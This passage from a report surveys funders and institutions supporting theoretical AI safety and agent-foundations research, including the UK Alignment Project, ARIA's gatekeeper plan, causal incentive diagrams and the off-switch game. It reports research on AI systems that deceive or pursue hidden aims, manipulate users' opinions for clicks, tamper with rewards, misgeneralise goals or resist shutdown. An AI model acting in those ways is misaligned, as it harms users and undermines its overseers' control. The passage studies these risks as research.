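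Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a standard optimiser will find. Silverstein helped develop an alternative whose results follow a known probability distribution. The project will test it on larger models and examine whether it can steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

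The third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it will deceive people or pursue hidden aims. A theory of agency could help, because developers need a way to tell how much agency a system has before they can minimise it.

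Bengio is also one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers, who UK AISI says guide its direction and research focus. The agenda contains a section on his Scientist AI proposal. AISI had promised to consider conflicts of interest when it assessed applications, and there is no evidence that Bengio influenced the decision on LawZero. But checks on individual decisions do not address how an adviser's ideas can shape an agenda before anyone applies.

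### Money from AI companies

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also support the fund. These companies have a commercial interest in what researchers conclude about their systems. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence how projects were chosen and would only increase the number of teams the fund could support, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

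The programme's rules did allow funders some influence, since each could score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI could still have kept its promise by not using that right. Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, is also one of the fund's advisers, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted at the launch. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company's preferences had affected the selection.

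One applicant asked whether the project's many funders would have to approve publications. AISI replied that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the type of project and the source of the money. Grantees own their results, but the Alignment Project receives a free, permanent licence that it can pass on to others. The licence matters less to theorists than to people who write software, because anyone can use a published theorem. Restrictions on publication would be more damaging to theorists, because specialists have to read a proof to find its mistakes.

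### Short terms and payment in arrears

AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, and that projects in the wider programme last six to 24 months. These were not strict limits, but even the longest recommended project would give a theorist only about as much time as Kidd thought exploratory researchers needed.

Applicants pointed out that AISI wanted projects to begin about two weeks after the funding agreement, which left no time to recruit. AISI answered that applicants could include recruitment in their timetable or ask for a later start. It said it would not reject a strong proposal just because the team still had to hire. It would pay for PhD students to work on a project, but not for a whole four-year doctorate.

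AISI normally paid grants monthly in arrears, after researchers had reported on agreed milestones. A professor can wait because the university pays their salary in the meantime, but an independent theorist would need savings or a host willing to advance the money. Milestones are also awkward for someone who cannot predict when a proof will work, though AISI said it would adjust reporting to the size and length of the grant. If a researcher moved to another university, the agreement ended.

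These terms suit AISI's target applicants reasonably well, because established academics keep their posts when a grant ends and can use a short project to try a new subject. It is not clear from the terms whether they will keep working on alignment after the funding ends.

### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the grants in February 2026, it said the next round would open that summer. By mid-August, it had written in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason for the change.

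The fund may have run out of money. AISI now says that the first round awarded more than £27 million to more than 60 projects, which is the whole sum it had announced in February, so a second round would have needed new contributions. By June, Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team, including some of the people behind the programme, had also left to found Resolution. The timing fits, but AISI has not said that their departure affected the programme. Resolution's grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, but little of it is for outside research.

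UK AISI directs applicants to its *Grants* page, which at the end of May described two older schemes. One offers up to £200,000 for research on problems such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. The other, on risks to society's wider systems, had already closed after choosing 20 projects. Neither is an obvious source of funding for work on a theory of agency.

The London conference took place two weeks after the deadline for full applications, so anyone it persuaded to work on alignment would have had to wait for the second round to apply. The mathematicians Iliad had offered to help apply to AISI also need another funder, unless AISI's next academic programme covers theory.

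## Other government and science-philanthropy programmes

Several other public agencies and science philanthropies fund theory about AI safety, but none funds agent foundations under that name. They pay for theory that might help to achieve a practical purpose, such as guaranteeing that an AI system will not cause harm, or getting AI systems that belong to different people to cooperate. Their reviewers therefore have a more definite question to answer than Open Philanthropy's had in 2016. They can ask whether a theorem would help with the stated purpose, without deciding whether it deepens anyone's understanding of agency. But a theorist who wins such a grant is vulnerable if the programme's purpose changes, as it did in the largest of these programmes.

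### ARIA's plan for guaranteed safety

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also paid for one of Dovetail's fellowships, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, wanted to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system that fully understands the consequences of another system's actions and keeps that system within agreed limits. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), the mathematician John Baez compared the idea to a mathematical box that can contain a powerful genie.

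People would first write a formal model of the relevant part of the world, with help from AI, and then a specification that states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. An AI system would produce a certificate, a proof that its behaviour meets the specification in the model, and a small, trusted program would check the proof.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for theorists, asked for models that cover a whole class of probabilities, because nobody knows the exact ones. If M is the class, c is the system that controls something and ε is the highest acceptable risk, then the proof must show that

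P(harm | c) ≤ ε for every P in M

Suppose a system that controls an electricity grid causes a blackout in 10 per cent of severe storms and never at other times. If forecasters know only that the daily chance of a severe storm is between 1 and 3 per cent, the daily risk of a blackout is at most 0.3 per cent, and the system meets a limit of 0.5 per cent. If the chance of a storm could be as high as 6 per cent, the risk could reach 0.6 per cent, and the same system would exceed the limit.

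ARIA's classes resemble the sets of probability distributions in Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism. But Kosoy studies what an agent should believe, whereas under ARIA's plan people write the set, and the proof covers what the AI system does, whatever it believes or wants. This avoids several of the hardest questions in agent foundations.

The hard part becomes building the model, because a proof gives no protection against a danger that the model leaves out. *Embedded Agency* starts from the observation that any model inside the world must leave things out. ARIA's most ambitious goal was a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe, which would be far harder to write than a model of one power grid. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann accepts that people will have to audit the specifications and assumptions very carefully, because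 the guarantee depends on them.

The checking step is more promising, because a proof can be much easier to check than to find. For example, a marble in a bowl must come to rest because friction keeps reducing its energy. Once someone has thought of using energy, a program can check that the energy always decreases, without following every path the marble might take. Thinking of a suitable quantity for a neural network that steers a power grid is much harder. Ammann wants AI systems to search for one, and nobody would have to trust those systems provided the checker was sound.

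### Who received the theory money

ARIA began with theory in April 2024 because most of the plan depended on it. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to spend about £1.9 million on a second, together about 9 per cent of the whole budget. It expected to make 10 to 16 awards and made 22.

ARIA's terms suited theorists unusually well. Individuals could apply, including people outside the UK if their work would benefit the programme in the UK. ARIA was willing to let early-career researchers lead projects, or to pay for more than 80 per cent of a senior academic's time. Applicants could define success as proving three properties of a mathematical construction, and could later switch problems after talking to the programme director. ARIA asked only for light quarterly reports and planned to announce its decisions six weeks after the deadline, far quicker than a full round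 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

In return, applicants had to choose a problem that ARIA's plan might need solved, and to specify, formally enough for a proof-checking program, what would count as a solution. Demski could have stated a tiling theorem that formally, but he would have struggled to show that the plan needed one. ARIA also planned to survey the researchers twice a year on how much they used one another's results. Such a survey encourages people to make their theories compatible, but it could count against someone whose subject has little in common with the rest.

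Most of the project leaders listed by ARIA are university specialists in logic, software verification or category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and combine. According to the University of Oxford, three of its groups received £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000. The total, about £1 million, is more than a quarter of the first-year budget in the call. Two independent researchers, the philosopher David Corfield and the category theorist Matteo Capucci, each led a project.

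Kosoy's project was the closest to agent foundations. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience hosted it. The team, which included Appel, proposed to prove regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents and for learners whose hypotheses specify only part of what will happen, which is also the subject of one of Kosoy's 2025 papers. Fernando Rosas of the University of Sussex proposed to use computational mechanics to determine how much detail a model of the world needs. This is relevant to how an agent can manage with a model much smaller than its surroundings, although ARIA wanted the work for more efficient and accurate simulations.

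### How ARIA's plan changed

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine learning part of the programme, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have rejected every team. AI companies' general models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the money to the software and mathematics for writing models and checking proofs.

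*Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on John Baez's blog Azimuth, reported that ARIA had separated all but a few of the theory teams from the main project and left them to do whatever they wanted. The remaining theorists would concentrate on some examples and on software for programming with category theory, a framework for building large systems out of smaller ones. Several of them were to write a 300-page account by September 2026. Baez knew some of the participants but was not one himself, and he apologised in advance for any errors.

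By August 2026 ARIA listed 15 of the theory projects as active, including Corfield's, Capucci's and Rosas's, and seven as closed, including Kosoy's. ARIA had originally committed money only until September 2025, so Kosoy's project may have closed because its grant ended.

In 2026, Ammann, who had founded PIBBSS, replaced Dalrymple as director of ARIA's programme, and Dalrymple became an adviser. ARIA also dropped the next round of work on applications such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity, where Dalrymple had suggested a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works. ARIA explained that it had underestimated how fast AI would advance and could no longer assume that developers would keep dangerous AI from becoming openly available. Ammann added that countries had become less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers.

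MIRI's leaders had also responded to faster progress by giving up on a long theoretical programme. ARIA was easier on its theorists, letting most of their projects continue, but it has no place for new ones. According to Ammann, ARIA had committed all the money for this part of the work by May 2026, and the programme will end in late 2027. ARIA is now inviting proposals only for secure software, from teams that will work in eight-week cycles.

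Dalrymple has since moved further from his original plan. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argues that global coordination on safe AI is no longer plausible. He still considers mathematical proofs essential, but now thinks the crucial question is whether aligned AI systems can recognise shared ideas of what is good and form coalitions to defend them. The question of how agents come to trust one another is much closer to agent foundations than most of the theory ARIA funded.

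### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offers larger grants. It invited proposals for its Science of Trustworthy AI programme until 17 May 2026 and planned to announce decisions that summer. Applicants could request either up to $1 million or $1 million to $5 million, over one to three years. A $5 million grant would be more than three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to narrow agent foundations between 2022 and 2025.

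According to Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*, a notice to its own researchers, the programme aimed to explain and forecast misalignment in the most advanced AI systems, to develop measurements and remedies that work widely, and to oversee systems with superhuman abilities while dealing with the risks of many AI systems interacting.

The first aim is the closest to a theory of agency. Schmidt Sciences wanted to know why current training and safety methods still produce models with "effective goals" that fail when conditions change. A model might appear to share its developers' goal in conditions that resemble its training, but pursue a different goal when conditions change. To predict this, researchers need an account of what it means for a trained network to have a goal. Altair's question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one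 is relevant, but he would probably have to connect his theorems to existing models to compete with groups that can test theirs.

Schmidt Sciences has also supported theory indirectly by backing the Alignment Project, whose grants include Bergemann and Morris's work on incentives. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists ARIA, UK Research and Innovation and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) among the other backers. A theorist who applies to several of these programmes may therefore encounter some of the same funders, as can happen in the smaller circle around Tallinn and Habryka.

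### The multi-agent safety call

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA jointly announced up to $10 million for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Grants of up to $300,000 are for exploratory studies, and grants of up to $1 million are for more ambitious projects.

The funders argue that testing each AI system separately is not enough. Suppose 50 trading agents each sell once, the first when the price has fallen 1 point, the second when it has fallen 2 points in total, and so on, and each sale lowers the price by another point. An initial fall of 1 point would then trigger every agent and end in a total fall of 51. If the third agent waited for a fall of 4 points instead of 3, the selling would stop after two sales and a total fall of 3. Testing the agents one at a time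 would show almost no difference between the two groups.

Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* sets out four research areas:

- Test environments, such as simulated marketplaces, are mainly an engineering problem.
- The science of agent networks is the most theoretical area. It covers how abilities emerge in groups, how networks become unstable, and how to detect dangerous properties that no single agent has.
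- Infrastructure for agents includes ways to establish identity, reputation and binding commitments. The funders wanted researchers to stress-test existing methods, but game theorists could help to explain when a commitment is credible.
- Oversight and control concerns methods for monitoring agents already in use.

The second area overlaps with agent foundations on the question of whether a group might begin to behave like an agent in its own right. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report on multi-agent risks, one of the three papers behind the call, lists this "emergent agency" among the dangers, and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames bear on the same question. But the rules, given in the Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, call for well-defined milestones that applicants can reach within one or two years, and for "philanthropic fit", a reason why companies would not solve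 the problem for commercial gain. Most agent foundations work would easily show philanthropic fit but would struggle to meet the milestone requirement.

Independent researchers could apply, but if chosen they must find a fiscal sponsor or join an eligible non-profit before receiving any money. Schmidt Sciences generally pays for the projects it funds one year at a time and does not guarantee the next, so a two-year grant may give a theorist only one year of secure funding. The call closed in early August, and the funders expected to announce decisions in the autumn.

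### The United States and Canada

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme on guarantees for machine learning, more than a year before ARIA's theory call. Proposals were due in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF said the programme aimed to design systems whose safety people could be highly confident of, even in extreme conditions. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million for NSF to distribute. This let Open Philanthropy support foundational research without assessing each proposal itself, which it had found difficult with MIRI.

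ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reported that 11 projects would share $10.9 million, about $1 million each. One was on reinforcement learning that follows a formal specification and uses what the system perceives. Another was on distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of possible rewards, not only the average, and so can account for rare disasters. Both are theoretical work on making a learning system reliable at a given task. Agent foundations researchers also want to know what happens to a system's goals when it changes itself.

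NSF has archived the programme and no longer accepts proposals under it. According to Granted AI, a company that helps people apply for grants, NSF was planning AI Forge in 2026 with DARPA, the US military's research agency. AI Forge was expected to offer about $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year, with a focus on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. Only universities would be eligible, so an independent theorist could not apply directly, and a year is short even for an academic theorist.

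Canada has a longer-running programme but has given little of its money to theory. CIFAR runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, which is worth 27 million Canadian dollars. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that it would focus first on known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's survival, a possibility that much of agent foundations is about.

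Its early grants reflect this choice. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) described ten projects that would each receive $100,000 for a year. They dealt with misinformation, generative AI and the safety of autonomous systems, according to CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). Bengio led one on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. By the end of 2025 CIFAR had awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). CIFAR then moved further from mathematics with *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), which invited proposals led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities.

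Canada's alignment money has gone through the UK. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) announced four Canadian projects within the Alignment Project, each with up to $165,000 a year. The $1 million is less than 4 per cent of the research programme's budget, and some of it may pay for experiments. Canada has thus left the choice of subjects largely to AISI, whose agenda at least includes questions about agency.

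### What an independent theorist can apply for

Most of these programmes have closed or exclude people without an institution. The Foresight Institute, a US non-profit that supports ambitious science and technology, is an exception. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme typically offers grants of $30,000 to $100,000, and individuals can apply until 31 October 2026. It usually pays the whole sum at once, which suits someone without savings. One of its funding areas covers ways for people and AI systems to work together and for alignment to emerge without central control.

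Some of Foresight's conditions would still be awkward for a theorist. It gives priority to projects that use AI as their main tool, and to people who will work regularly from its offices in San Francisco or Berlin. It also wants concrete results within one to three years, because it expects advanced AI soon. Demski, who says that AI models now help him make progress on his proofs, might meet the condition on AI use. Applicants can let Foresight pass their proposal to Lightcone Commons, which lets them reach a second group of donors without another application.

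| Programme | Sum | Years | Theoretical part | Can independent researchers apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million in total | 2024 to 2027 | 22 projects on modelling, uncertainty and proof | They could apply to the theory call, which has closed |
| UK AISI, the Alignment Project | £27 million | First grants in 2026 | Complexity, game and learning theory, with some questions on agency | Yes, usually through a host, but no second round in 2026 is likely |
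| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | Up to $5 million a grant | 2026 call; grants last 1 to 3 years | How models acquire goals; risks from interacting systems | Yes, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, but the call has closed |
| Multi-agent safety call | Up to $10 million in total | 2026 call; grants last 1 to 2 years | Science of agent networks; some work on commitments | Yes, with a fiscal sponsor, but the call has closed |
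| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million for 11 projects | Calls in 2023 and 2024 | Guarantees for learning systems | Closed to everyone |
| NSF and DARPA, AI Forge | About $750,000 to $3 million a grant | Planned for 2026 | Probably little | No, universities only |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute research programme | 27 million Canadian dollars | From 2025 | Little, apart from four projects in the Alignment Project | Unclear |
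| Foresight Institute | Usually $30,000 to $100,000 a grant | 2026 call | Coordination and decentralised alignment | Yes, until 31 October 2026 |

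## Theory of agency in AI companies and universities

Theorists employed by a company or university do not have to fund their salaries grant by grant. These employers can also offer expert reviewers, students and, at companies, access to the AI systems that a theory of agency ought to describe. The jobs are not always secure. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) advertised a one-year post at the university's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) for $124,200 to $156,000 a year. Any extension depended on performance and continued funding.

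The Causal Incentives Working Group, an informal network that uses diagrams of cause and effect to study agents, best illustrates the other advantages. Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded it in late 2020, according to FHI. The group's website lists 17 papers from 2021 to 2024, 16 of them published in conferences or journals. Its main paper corrected a published criterion for which observations can help an agent make a decision, and two papers from outside the group later reached the same result independently. Few independent agent foundations researchers get their proofs checked so thoroughly. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, and Canada's research council for natural sciences supported the main paper, so ordinary research funders sometimes pay for a theory of agency.

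### How the diagrams work

A causal influence diagram contains the agent's decisions, its utility (whatever it is trying to maximise) and the other things that matter in the situation. An arrow means one thing directly influences another. An arrow into a decision means the agent knows that fact when it chooses.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved in *Agent Incentives* (2021) that an agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows in a causal diagram runs from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. A man watering his lawn would like to control the weather, which affects his grass, but he has no incentive to try because no arrow runs from his watering to the weather.

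The paper's main safety example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence what the user clicks, so the path is:

posts → opinions → clicks

Suppose the system shows a user 100 posts a week for two weeks and chooses between a calm feed and an inflammatory one. The user clicks on 50 per cent of calm posts. They click on 40 per cent of inflammatory posts at first, but on 80 per cent once a week of reading them has changed their opinions.

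| Feed | Real clicks, week 1 | Real clicks, week 2 | Total real clicks | Clicks predicted for the original user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Inflammatory | 40 | 80 | 120 | 80 |

A system rewarded for real clicks will choose the inflammatory feed. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, and it chooses the calm feed. The designers must not train the model on users whose opinions have already shifted, because it would then predict the higher click rate for inflammatory posts and restore the incentive to change opinions.

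A diagram like this can reveal a danger before anyone trains the system, but it does not show how strong the incentive is. If the user clicked on only 55 per cent of inflammatory posts in the second week, the inflammatory feed would earn 95 clicks and the system would choose the calm one, yet the diagram would be the same. The designers must also know the causal relationships, which is easier when they have chosen the system's reward themselves. Without the incentive, the system could still change opinions by accident.

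*Agent Incentives* uses the same method to study fairness and obedience. For example, a university might predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. If race affects which school a student attends and the school affects grades, the most accurate prediction will depend indirectly on race. Without the school data, the system has no incentive to make predictions that depend on race. Designers may, however, want a system to have an incentive to respond when someone presses its shutdown button.

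Other researchers have taken up the diagrams. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists uses such as modelling systems that tamper with their own reward and defining when an AI system is honest or manipulative. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) describes a more practical use, in which a language model draws a diagram of its task, consults it before acting and revises it as it learns more. But even a correct diagram describes what an ideal agent would do, and a real agent may act differently. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore calls this kind of analysis descriptive, and proposes measuring whether incentives change an agent's behaviour.

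### What counts as an agent

Researchers have to decide which parts of a system are agents before they can draw a diagram of it. *Discovering Agents*, a paper by members of the group, defines an agent, in DeepMind's (2022) summary, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If watering turned grass brown, a man using a sprinkler would stop, but a sprinkler on a timer would keep running, so only the man is an agent under this definition.

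The definition leaves a puzzle about systems with several parts. In a common reinforcement learning design, an "actor" chooses actions to get high scores from a "critic", which tries to predict the real reward accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself, yet together they behave as if they did. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give this as a case where their rule for a single decision fails in *Incentives from a causal perspective*.

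Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) address this problem in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* by treating a group as one agent if a simpler model, in which the group acts rationally towards a goal, correctly predicts what its members do together. The actor and critic pass this test, with the reward as their shared goal. Jørgensen and colleagues also require that an agent's behaviour change in at least some circumstances, because any behaviour counts as rational when every outcome satisfies the goal equally. They used the method to estimate how far different voting systems make a group of voters act like one agent.

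Two of them work in Copenhagen and the third works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, so the approach has spread beyond DeepMind and Oxford. Their question is close to the worry about "emergent agency" that motivated the foundation's 2026 multi-agent call.

### Work at Google DeepMind in 2025

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind proved the theorem that Dovetail fellow Santiago Cifuentes later extended. They started from an old dispute about whether a capable agent needs an internal model of the world or can rely on good reactions alone.

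The proof uses choices between two goals that the agent cannot both achieve. For example, a researcher could ask a robot to try a stiff door ten times and get it open either at most six times or at least seven, and to signal at the start which result it is aiming for. A competent robot will pick the more likely result, so its choices over many such pairs show how often it expects the door to open.

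Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. The theorem covers agents that can pursue goals with up to n steps and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. For these agents,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If an action works half the time, and an agent achieves goals of up to 101 steps at least half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5), the estimate of the action's success rate is within 10 percentage points of the truth. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, it is within 1 point. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not reveal anything about the world.

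This is a partial answer to Altair's question about whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one. The theorem applies whatever the agent's design, so it would cover a machine that looks up every move in an enormous table. The agent's behaviour must contain information about the world, but researchers might not find a separate part inside the agent that works as a model. The proof assumes a finite world that the agent sees completely and whose rules never change.

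Richens and Everitt showed in an earlier paper that an agent needs a causal model to keep performing well when its environment changes. Everitt (2025) pointed out that an agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new tasks in the same environment.

The other main result of 2025 was experimental. Everitt and his co-authors measured how fully language models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal. A model that can measure blocks and stack them might still build a poor tower because it does not measure them first. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that they found this quality to be measurably different from performance and consistent from one task to another. The paper also warns that behaviour alone identifies an agent's goal only under assumptions that language models probably do not meet, such as perfect generalisation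 to new environments. It looks for traces of goals inside the model instead. Either study would be difficult for theorists without access to capable models.

The group's staffing is harder to establish because its website has no list of members. The site invites anyone working on a related problem to contact Everitt about joining the group's meetings. Everitt (2022) described himself as leading a small team on causal approaches at DeepMind, and in 2025 he still described himself as a safety researcher there and the group's leader. He also led the causal incentives track planned for the first ILIAD. The group depends a good deal on him, as many of the independent groups do on their founders.

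### CHAI at Berkeley

CHAI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016, studies how to build AI systems that serve people's preferences without knowing exactly what those preferences are. The off-switch game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, shows why uncertainty might help. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner, who knows which. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is zero. If it first gives the owner a chance to switch it off, the owner will prevent the bad outcome, so the expected value is 5. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and may lose value if the owner sometimes presses the switch by mistake.

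Like MIRI's researchers, Russell's group wanted a system that would accept correction, but they used ordinary game theory and stayed in a university. Open Philanthropy funded them from the start with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, 2016), while it gave MIRI $500,000 for one year.

CHAI's recent work is mostly about existing kinds of AI system. Longterm Wiki's *CHAI News & Research Updates* lists subjects such as coordination between people and AI, political neutrality, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The listed subject closest to a theory of agency is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. CHAI's job notice does not make clear how much of this work is theoretical, or who now funds most of it.

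### The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab

At Carnegie Mellon University, Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) tries to adapt game theory to advanced AI agents, with an emphasis on cooperation. Many of our intuitions about strategy, and even about how to form beliefs, come from thinking about people. Conitzer argues that these intuitions may not hold for AI agents, which designers can make very unlike us.

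Unlike the players in ordinary game theory, AI agents might be able to read each other's programs, which can change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both refuse. If only one refuses, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Ordinary game theory predicts that both will refuse, because refusing earns more whatever the other does. But if both agents run a program that cooperates only with an identical program, both earn 3 points, and an owner who swaps in a different program can earn at most 1. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a talk about the lab, Conitzer describes using such differences to avoid "tragedies of algorithmic interaction".

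FOCAL studies questions close to those MIRI asked about how agents can reason about copies of themselves, but it does so in a computer science department. Carnegie Mellon also gave Conitzer affiliations with its philosophy department and business school. Evidently, a subject that falls between disciplines can find a place in a university if an established professor takes it up. Conitzer was already well known for other work, and a young theorist could not expect a similar welcome.

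FOCAL began with $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research. That is more than twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to narrow agent foundations between 2022 and 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation, whose grant to FOCAL ran from 2021 to 2025, got its money from a $15 million commitment by Macroscopic Ventures, a private philanthropic funder. FOCAL therefore depended on outside philanthropy as much as many independent groups do, but received much more money.

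The money has helped train students through degree programs, which independent groups cannot offer. FOCAL taught a course on cooperative AI in spring 2025, and one of its doctoral students, Emanuel Tewolde, appears in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. He studies how people and AI systems can reach better outcomes in strategic interactions.

### AIXI's descendants

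Marcus Hutter's AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with planning. It gives every program that could be generating its observations a starting weight that halves with each extra bit of length. It then drops the programs that its observations rule out and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining ones.

No computer could run AIXI, so some researchers look for approximations. The blog post *Approximating Solomonoff Induction* discusses reasonably effective approximations of the prediction part. Another post on the same blog, *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, describes a conference paper by the blogger's doctoral student, whose method lets a person give an AIXI-like agent new candidate models while it is running. This is one practical response to the problem that an agent's hypotheses may not include the truth. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial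 Intelligence* (Catt, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, dealt with the theory itself. Hutter was one of Catt's supervisors.

AIXI is also a natural model for studying embedded agency. It considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, but no computer can simulate AIXI, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains another agent like itself. Reflective oracles, which MIRI's researchers helped develop, can extend its hypotheses to include such worlds.

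Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo supervised by Ming Li and advised by Hutter, works on this problem. In *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of forum posts, he argues that AIXI should be a central framework for agent foundations. Researchers have usually stated AIXI's limitations informally. Wyeth wants to state them as theorems, and expects that many can be fixed or will never arise in practice. For example, he disputed a claim that AIXI with a reflective oracle would factor in the complexity of its own possible actions. He answered that its starting weights do not affect its choices in that way, and that the result probably depends on which oracle it uses.

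Wyeth's doctoral position is the closest any university comes to supporting agent foundations in the narrow sense. It depends on one student and on supervisors who accept the subject, and a doctorate lasts only a few years. Related ideas also appear in research on groups of learning agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a framework for such groups and cites both the world-model theorem and Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs.

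### Other companies

Google DeepMind employs people who publish on the theory of agency. Besides Everitt's group, it has employed Hutter, who is introduced as a senior research scientist there in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter*. The same interview mentions his earlier work with Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote *Agent Incentives*. Support from a co-founder may help explain why DeepMind pursues the subject, though no one there seems to have said so.

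It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or other companies employ anyone mainly to work on the theory of agency. OpenAI and Anthropic both support the UK's Alignment Project, which funded Bergemann and Morris's work on incentives, but a company can fund outside theory without employing theorists. Job titles would not settle the question either, since Everitt calls himself an "AGI safety researcher", which could equally describe someone who runs experiments.

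### How far institutions replace MIRI

A company can redirect its staff when its priorities change, as MIRI did in 2017 and 2024. Everitt and his colleagues have run more experiments on language models since 2021, but they also proved the world-model theorem in 2025. It is unclear whether company priorities caused the change, since researchers interested in agents would probably want to study language models anyway.

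Universities pressure theorists to choose problems that they can finish and publish. The causal diagrams suit this because a researcher can look for a rule that works on every diagram of a certain type and then prove it. The 2021 paper covers only agents that make one decision, and later papers extend the results step by step. A theorist looking for the right definition of trust has no comparable sequence of publishable results. Supervisors can still leave room for unusual work. In his Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), Carey thanks his supervisor for the freedom to work on "all kinds of projects", and he ends by discussing where causal models of incentives fail as models of AI safety.

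Judging by the titles and summaries on its website, the Causal Incentives Working Group has taken up some of MIRI's subjects but not others. The table compares MIRI's original programme with the nearest work in companies and universities.

| MIRI's subject | Nearest work | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | A 2023 paper by the Causal Incentives group that uses causal graphs to define different decision theories; FOCAL's work on cooperation | The paper defines the theories but does not ask which one an agent would keep after modifying itself |
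| Logical uncertainty | None on the Causal Incentives group's list | |
| An agent's trust in itself and its successors | The group's papers on reward tampering and human control | They concern whether an agent interferes with its reward or accepts correction, not whether it would approve a successor |
| Embedded agency | Wyeth's work on AIXI | It starts from an agent with unlimited computing power |

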